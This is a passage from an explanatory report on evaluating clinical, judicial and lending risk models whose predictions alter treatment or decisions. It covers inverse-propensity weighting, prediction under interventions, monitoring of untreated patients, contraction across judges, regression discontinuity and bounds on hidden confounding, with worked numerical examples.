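Random predictions are also harder to justify than a holdout. A patient in a holdout receives ordinary care, but a random "low risk" label could persuade a doctor to withhold treatment from someone in danger. The test is easier to defend for a website's recommendations than for a diagnosis. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that it may be unethical in some settings, and add that if the influence is too subtle for a practical test to detect and no other method will work, it may be wrong to deploy a model there.

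### When a newer model replaces the one on trial

The AI Consult trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. At the same pace, enrolling 52,000 patients would have taken more than a year before any analysis began. Newer OpenAI models became available during the 2025 study, and Penda had designed the tool to make switching models easy. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to reason better and give safer advice.

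Results about the advice itself, such as the 4% of red alerts that the panel judged unsafe or inappropriate, are the most likely to become outdated. Other findings depend less on the model. Most patients in primary care will still recover whatever the clinician does, and a better model cannot help if clinicians don't follow its advice. Clinicians may follow a better model more closely, but they may also check less themselves, with the risks described earlier.

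Clinics could keep assigning the tool at random while they update the model, as in a permanent holdout. This would eventually provide enough patients to detect a small benefit, but the result would be an average over several models. That average would help a clinic decide whether to keep offering AI advice, but it could hide harm done by a new version.

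## How much can be recovered without randomising?

Most hospitals, courts and banks have never run a holdout or a randomised trial of their models, but they have years of ordinary records. On the ward where staff treated every flagged patient, such records could not show how much risk those patients would have faced without treatment. But staff usually act on some warnings and ignore others, and the untreated patients provide some evidence of what would have happened to the treated ones without treatment. The quality of that evidence depends on why staff left those patients untreated.

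### Three conditions

Analysts can estimate the risk without treatment from ordinary records if three conditions hold:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome of an untreated patient is the outcome that patient would have under "no treatment" as the analysts define it, and likewise for treated patients. This fails if "treated" covers both patients who received fluids alone and patients who also received hydrocortisone, because the estimate then describes a mixture of two treatments.
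- **No unmeasured common causes.** The records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Among patients who look the same in the records, the choice is then as good as random.
- **Positivity.** For the risk without treatment, it is enough that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. The effect of treatment requires some chance of each.

Suppose staff on the ward now treat only half of the 1,000 flagged patients. Half of the 1,000 look unwell when a nurse visits them, and staff treat 80% of these patients but only 20% of the others. The treatment still prevents three quarters of events.

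| | Look unwell | Look well | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| True risk without treatment | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of going untreated | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Untreated patients | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Events among untreated patients | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Weight of each untreated patient | 5 | 1.25 | – |
| Weighted events | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The model's prediction of 40% is correct, but only 140 of the 500 untreated patients (28%) have a dangerous drop in blood pressure. The rate is too low because four fifths of the untreated patients looked well. *Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects this in the same way that Stripe corrected for the payments it blocked. Each untreated patient's weight is one divided by the chance of going untreated, so a patient who looked unwell counts as five:

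risk without treatment = (60 / 0.2 + 80 / 0.8) / 1,000 = 400 / 1,000 = 40%

The same correction changes the event rate with treatment from 13% to 10%. The hospital can then see that treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, whereas a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients would suggest only 15. Stripe set its probabilities, but the hospital has to estimate its own from its records.

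The weighted figure of 40% equals the risk without action only if staff would have treated none of these patients without the flag.

### When weighting fails

If staff treat every patient who looks unwell, that group has no untreated patients to represent it, and the formula divides by zero. The hospital still knows that the other 500 patients would have had about 100 events without treatment. The 500 who looked unwell could have had anywhere from 0 to 500 events, so the overall risk without treatment could be between 10% and 60%.

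Leaving one patient untreated barely helps. If staff treat 499 of the 500 patients who look unwell, the one untreated patient is weighted to represent all 500. The estimated event rate is then 60% if that patient has an event and 10% if not, although the true rate is 40% either way.

Suppose that staff treat half of the patients, as in the table, but nobody records how the patients looked. Every flagged patient then appears to have had a 50% chance of going untreated and receives a weight of 2. The estimated event rate is 28%, the same as with no correction. The hospital would conclude that a perfectly accurate model exaggerates the danger, and data from more patients would only make it more confident in the wrong figure. This error is likely in practice because staff have good reason to ignore warnings about patients who seem well.

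Doctors face a harder version of this problem after a cardiac arrest. If they expect a patient's brain not to recover, they may withdraw life support, and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that these decisions depend on the same judgements of prognosis that a model is supposed to support. They may also depend on things doctors notice at the bedside but never record. The assumptions behind weighting are then difficult to justify.

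Researchers often fill such gaps by assuming the earlier decision was right. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) calls this practice ubiquitous in biomedical research. Every patient taken off life support then counts as someone who would not have recovered, so a model that agrees with past doctors will look accurate even where they were wrong. A more cautious version, from *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, fills in the missing outcome only where decision-makers consistently agree. That is reasonable if their agreement comes from expertise, but it cannot reveal a mistake they all share.

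### Extrapolating past a fixed rule

Positivity fails completely when software blocks every case above a cut-off. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) studies this problem at Meta, whose financial systems block users suspected of fraud. Meta wants to know how many of those users were innocent, but regulations may forbid random overrides like Stripe's, and human reviewers make many errors.

Instead of weighting, analysts can fit a model of fraud to the allowed cases and use it to predict the fraud rate among the blocked ones. Tocker compared several methods in simulations where a fixed rule decided which cases to block.

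| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Predicting fraud with a model of the right form | 1.7 |
| Predicting fraud with a model of the wrong form | 3.6 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | About 11 |
| Matching cases with similar chances of being blocked | About 45 |

The prediction method does better because it assumes that the pattern among allowed cases continues among blocked ones. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 94% of the time when the model had the right form, but only 72% of the time when it had the wrong form. Ten times as much data reduced the wrong model's average error only from 3.6 to 2.9 points.

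Tocker also tried the methods on 284,807 real card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, by pretending to block the 100 payments with the highest scores. The best method paired each of these 100 payments with ten allowed payments that had similar predicted chances of fraud. Its average error was 3.3 points, compared with 8.8 for weighting. Tocker could measure these errors because the data included the outcomes of all 100 payments. A company that really blocks payments can't check whether fraud follows the same pattern above its cut-off as below it.

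### Predicting the risk under each treatment

A doctor deciding what to do for one flagged patient needs more than an average for all of them. Zezulka and Genin proposed predicting each person's outcome with and without the intervention, which medical statisticians call *prediction under interventions*. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary models do not provide these predictions.

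Including treatment as a predictor and then switching it on and off can give a misleading estimate of the treatment's effect. The PREDICT model, built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the chance of heart disease or a stroke within five years. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, the estimate is 15%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers it to 11%. The drugs do not cause this difference. As Ansari and colleagues warned, treatment can be a sign of higher risk, and the model has no entry for an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure.

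Building the model only from people who do not take the drugs would not help. It would again give this woman a risk of about 11%, because those people would be healthier than she is. Restricting the data to one treatment group is nevertheless common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes on ECMO life support. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although the main stated aim of 11 was to help decide who should start it.

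Ignoring treatment causes the same problem as with the asthma patients, whose predicted risk was low because of the care they received. QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide whom to offer statins, predicts the risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years. Its developers did not account for people who began taking statins during those years, so a score may likewise be low because similar people later took them.

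Adding predictors can also mislead. In a study of more than 17 million adults in England, smokers seemed less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. The model included lung diseases that smoking can cause, which removed part of the harm of smoking from the comparison. The researchers warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but policymakers in France nearly excluded smokers from measures to shield vulnerable people.

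Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state which treatment each predicted risk assumes, who the model is for and when a doctor should use it. Developers also need data on the reasons for past treatment, even if the final model doesn't use those reasons as predictors. Trials avoid the problem of hidden reasons, but they are often small, exclude many kinds of patient and lose people who stop taking the treatment.

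### Checking predictions about treatments people did not have

For each person, analysts can directly check only the prediction for the treatment that person received. To check the prediction for the other treatment, they have to weight or model the records, which requires the same assumptions they used to build the prediction model. On the ward where nobody recorded how patients looked, a model built from the untreated patients would predict a risk of 28%. A weighted check would also give 28%, so it would not reveal that the prediction was wrong.

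A sequential model, which doctors use on the same person at several visits, can also count a treatment's benefit twice, even if the model seems sensible (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*). Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of heart disease and a systolic blood pressure of 140. A drug would lower the pressure to 130 and, through that alone, cut the risk by a fifth, to 16%. The patient takes the drug, and at the next visit the pressure is 130. The model lowers its estimate to 16% because of the new reading, then cuts it by another fifth because the patient is on the drug. The result is 12.8%, although the only change is one that the first prediction had already allowed for.

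Their simplest remedy is to keep using the blood pressure from before treatment. Another, which works better when there are many possible treatments, calculates each treatment's effect from how much it changes blood pressure and other risk factors. Sperrin and colleagues applied their models to the records of 4 million people in the UK. Their calibration index, which measures the typical gap between predicted and observed risk, was 0.005, or half a percentage point, when they fixed the effects of the risk factors at their causal values. It fell to 0.001 when they used an ordinary predictive model for the first visit and applied the causal effects only to later changes.

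The gap shrank because of the ordinary predictive part, so the improvement is not evidence that the treatment effects are right. Calibration can even favour a model with the wrong effects. Sperrin and colleagues note that ordinary models commonly treat blood-pressure drugs as raising the risk, as PREDICT does, because that fits the records better. Their own approach relies on knowing which factors cause which, and assumes that any two treatments with the same effect on blood pressure reduce heart disease equally through that effect. Evidence for such assumptions has to come from outside the records, such as from trials.

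### Monitoring only the untreated patients

A hospital may not need a full estimate of the risk without treatment to tell whether its model is getting worse. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose following only the patients who receive standard care, with no extra treatment. Their method keeps a running total of the differences between these patients' outcomes and their predicted risks, and raises an alarm if the total grows larger than chance would explain.

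This can work even though the untreated patients are unusual, provided the hospital compares patients with the same score. It also requires either that staff choose whom to treat using only the score and other recorded facts, or that any hidden difference between untreated patients and the rest stays constant. It does not work for overall measures such as the AUC, which change whenever staff begin to treat a different mix of patients.

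The second assumption, which is new and less demanding, is that the gap between the event rate among untreated patients and the true average risk stays the same over time. Among the ward's patients with a score of 40%, those whom staff leave untreated have events 28% of the time, 12 points below the true average risk for everyone with that score. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 38% and the gap has not changed, the true risk must have risen to 50%. The hospital can detect this 10-point rise without knowing the size of the gap, but it cannot tell from the same data whether the original 40% was right.

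If staff become better at spotting the patients in danger, the gap may widen to 22 points just as the true risk rises to 50%. The rate among untreated patients then stays at 28%, so the rise in risk triggers no alarm. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, a change at the worst possible moment in how staff chose patients cut the chance of detecting a fault by 30%. They consider this timing unlikely, since staff would have to know exactly when the model began to fail.

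Trust in the model can also delay an alarm. In another simulation, staff treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and nearly nobody below it. The system took much longer to detect the change when risks changed most among high-risk patients, because few of those patients were still untreated. Trust made little difference when risks changed at both ends of the scale.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-sickness drugs. The system's running total began to climb in May 2020, and it raised an alarm late that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infection may have affected their health. The anaesthetists had also changed how they gave anti-sickness drugs, which could have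 altered both who went untreated and who fell ill. Feng and colleagues had set the system to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the alarm was a reason to investigate but didn't prove a fault.

The method has a practical advantage over monitoring with weights. As Feng and colleagues explain in their later work on hospital readmissions, a hospital that uses weights must first run the model for a while to learn how doctors respond to it. If the doctors' response then changes, the hospital has to estimate the weights again.

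### Using differences between decision-makers

Existing procedures sometimes provide part of the randomisation that a trial would. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more of them than others. A lenient judge's records then include outcomes for the kind of defendant a strict judge would have jailed.

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues use this to compare a model with human decision-makers. Their method, called *contraction*, works as follows:

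1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants.
2. Use the model to score everyone whom that judge released.
3. Count the highest-scoring of these defendants as jailed, one after another, until the share still released matches that of a stricter judge.
4. Count how many of the remaining defendants missed court or committed a crime, and divide by all the cases the lenient judge heard.
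5. Compare this failure rate with the stricter judge's.

Suppose each judge hears 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 fail. To match the strict judge, the model has to jail 200 of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released. If 80 of the remaining 700 fail, the model's failure rate is 8% of all cases heard, compared with the strict judge's 12%. The court recorded every failure in this calculation, so nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, and the comparison holds even if the judges noticed things that are missing from the files.

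Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied the same question for bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that this work showed algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing repeat offending, but calls contraction a heuristic.

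The method depends on having a lenient judge. In the example, it cannot test a policy of releasing 95% of defendants, because no judge released that many. If the most lenient judge had released only half, it could not have tested a release rate of 70% either. It also evaluates the model only on the lenient judge's cases, so the result is imprecise if that judge has heard few.

Contraction also leaves the lenient judge's 100 jailed defendants in jail, even if the model would have released some of them. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that the method therefore picks one value from a range of possible ones. Suppose the model, working alone, would release 40 of those 100 and jail 40 more of the others. If 15 of those 40 others had failed, the model would have 65 known failures and 40 unknown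 outcomes, so its total could be anywhere from 65 to 105. Even 105 is fewer than the strict judge's 120, but with a less lenient judge the range could easily have included 120.

### Imagining a judge who releases everyone

Bail judges in New York City also receive cases almost at random and differ in how many defendants they release. Economists have used these differences to estimate how all defendants would behave if released. A judge who released everyone would have a complete record of outcomes. No such judge exists, so the economists extend the trend among real judges to a release rate of 100%.

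| Share released | Share of released defendants who fail |
|---|---|
| 70% | 14% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% (no such judge) | 20%, if the trend continues |

With these invented figures, the estimated failure rate for all defendants is 20%. The court could use this estimate to judge whether a risk score is too high or too low on average, which contraction does not reveal. But even the most lenient judge would jail the last tenth of defendants, and they may be more likely to fail than the trend suggests. Without assuming a trend, the court could conclude from that judge's records only that the overall rate is between 16.2% and 26.2%. The lower figure assumes that none of the jailed defendants would have failed, and the higher that all would have.

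Both this method and contraction require that the choice of judge does not itself change how defendants behave. This would be false if strict judges also imposed tougher conditions on the people they released. Rambachan and colleagues mention similar sources of variation elsewhere, such as the shift or day of the week on which a patient arrives at hospital. If night staff responded to fewer alerts than day staff, a hospital could use that difference to study a warning system, but only if night and day patients were similar and otherwise received the same care.

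### Comparing patients on either side of an alert threshold

Many warning systems trigger an action only when a score passes a threshold. Patients with scores just above the threshold differ very little from those just below it, but only the first group receives the treatment. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups almost as if chance had assigned the treatment, a method known as *regression discontinuity*.

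Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more and nobody else. If about 30% of patients just below the threshold have an event and 7.5% of those just above it do, the treatment lowers the risk by about 22.5 percentage points. The rate just below the threshold also shows that the model is right for these patients. Weighting would fail here because no patient above the threshold goes untreated. Regression discontinuity instead assumes that risk changes smoothly with the score, so a sudden drop at the threshold must come from the treatment.

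Hospitals often update their models and thresholds, which breaks the usual version of the method because one patient's outcome can change the model and so affect whether the next patient is treated. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) propose calculating the scores that every version of the model would have given each patient, relative to the threshold in force at the time. They then compare patients whose whole sets of scores are similar.

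They tested this in simulations of a programme to prevent heart disease. In one, the clinic began by referring patients with a predicted risk above 10%, then adjusted the threshold after every 100 patients, aiming to refer about 30%. The threshold settled at about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised the chance of attending a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3–28.8), close to the true effect of 24.7. The estimate was less precise when the clinic updated the model itself and the outcome was heart disease. The method then estimated an effect of 13.2 points (interval 3.9–22.5), compared with a true effect of 9.0.

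Across 2,000 repetitions of each simulation, the method had less bias and smaller errors than weighting or a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients. But the outcomes were simulated, and real clinics may violate the method's assumptions. If doctors nudge a patient's score over the threshold because they are worried about that patient, the patients on either side of the threshold are no longer alike. If some patients ignore a referral, the method estimates only an intention-to-treat effect.

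The main limitation is that the result applies only near the threshold. On the ward with a threshold of 30%, it gives little information about patients with a risk of 80%, for whom the treatment might work much better or not at all. The method also requires more patients than a trial, since only those near the threshold contribute to the estimate. A moving threshold helps a little. Patients with a 12% risk might receive treatment while the threshold is 10% and go without when it rises to 15%, so the hospital sees outcomes with and without treatment at that level of risk.

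### Putting limits on what is hidden

All of these methods produce a single figure by assuming that some hidden difference is zero, constant or smooth. Rambachan and colleagues instead ask analysts to state how large the hidden difference could be, and calculate the range of results that follows. For people with the same recorded characteristics,

overall risk = risk among observed cases + share unobserved × δ

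Here δ (delta) is the risk among the unobserved cases minus the risk among the observed ones. On the ward where nobody recorded how patients looked, 28% of the 500 untreated patients had an event. The other half of the patients were treated, so nobody observed what would have happened to them without treatment. The analysts might believe that, without treatment, these patients' risk would have been at least 28%, but no more than some multiple of that.

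| Treated patients' risk if they had gone untreated | Range for all flagged patients |
|---|---|
| The same as for untreated patients | 28% |
| Up to 1.5 times as high | 28–35% |
| Up to twice as high | 28–42% |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 14–64% |

In the example, the treated patients' true risk without treatment was 52%, or about 1.9 times as high. A limit of 2 gives a range that includes the correct answer of 40%, but a limit of 1.5 does not. The data can't show which limit is right, so analysts have to defend their choice with medical knowledge or other studies. Collecting data on more patients makes the estimates of the range's two ends more precise but does not narrow the range.

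The method also gives ranges for a model's accuracy. Suppose one model predicts a risk of 40% for these patients and another predicts 28%. The first has the lower squared error if the true risk is above 34%, and the second if it is below. If the true risk is 34%, the treated patients would have had a 40% risk without treatment, about 1.4 times that of the untreated patients. The hospital can't see what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. But a doctor who knows how staff choose whom to treat may be able to judge whether the treated patients' risk without treatment was at least 1.4 times that of the others, and therefore which model is more accurate.

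Other approaches assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors could have influenced past decisions. Rambachan and colleagues think this limit is harder to judge, particularly when several people made the decision. In lending, for example, a bank decides whether to offer a loan and the applicant then decides whether to accept it. Most people would find it easier to say how much riskier the rejected applicants might be.

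Additional data can supply the limits. A bank that rejected someone for a mortgage may still know whether that person defaulted on a credit card. Card defaults narrow the range if they are as informative about mortgage defaults for rejected applicants as for accepted ones. Randomly assigned decision-makers can also narrow it, without anyone having to extend a trend to an imaginary judge. Each decision-maker's records give a range for the same population, and the truth must lie where the ranges overlap. But the method still needs a form of positivity, namely some observed outcomes for every kind of case.

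Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loan applications at a large commercial bank in Australia. Changing the assumptions about the hidden risk changed which applicants their models rated as high or low risk, enough to affect who would receive credit. They also found that an existing credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes when the analysis ignored hidden differences. They then calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to vanish among all applicants, which they call the *breakdown* level. People who know the bank's lending can then debate whether differences of that size are plausible.

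### Matching the method to the records

The methods suit different records, and a hospital or court may be able to use only one or two of them.

| Method | Main assumptions | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weighting | No unmeasured common causes; positivity | Average risk with and without treatment |
| Prediction under interventions | The same, or treatment effects from trials that apply to these patients | Each patient's risk under each option |
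| Monitoring untreated patients | Hidden selection is absent or constant | Changes in risk at a given score |
| Contraction | Random assignment of cases; a lenient decision-maker | Failure rate if a model refuses more cases than that person did |
| Extending the trend across judges | Random assignment; the trend continues | Average risk if everyone were released |
| Regression discontinuity | A strict threshold; smooth risks; no manipulation of scores | Effect of the action near the threshold |
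| Bounds | A stated limit on hidden differences | A range for the risk or the model's accuracy |

On the original ward, where no flagged patient went untreated, neither weighting nor bounds can narrow the range. Regression discontinuity could still help if the flag depends on a continuous score and staff leave patients just below the threshold untreated. The hospital would then learn whether the model is right about borderline patients. For the highest-scoring patients, it would need a holdout, or evidence from another hospital that sometimes leaves such patients untreated.
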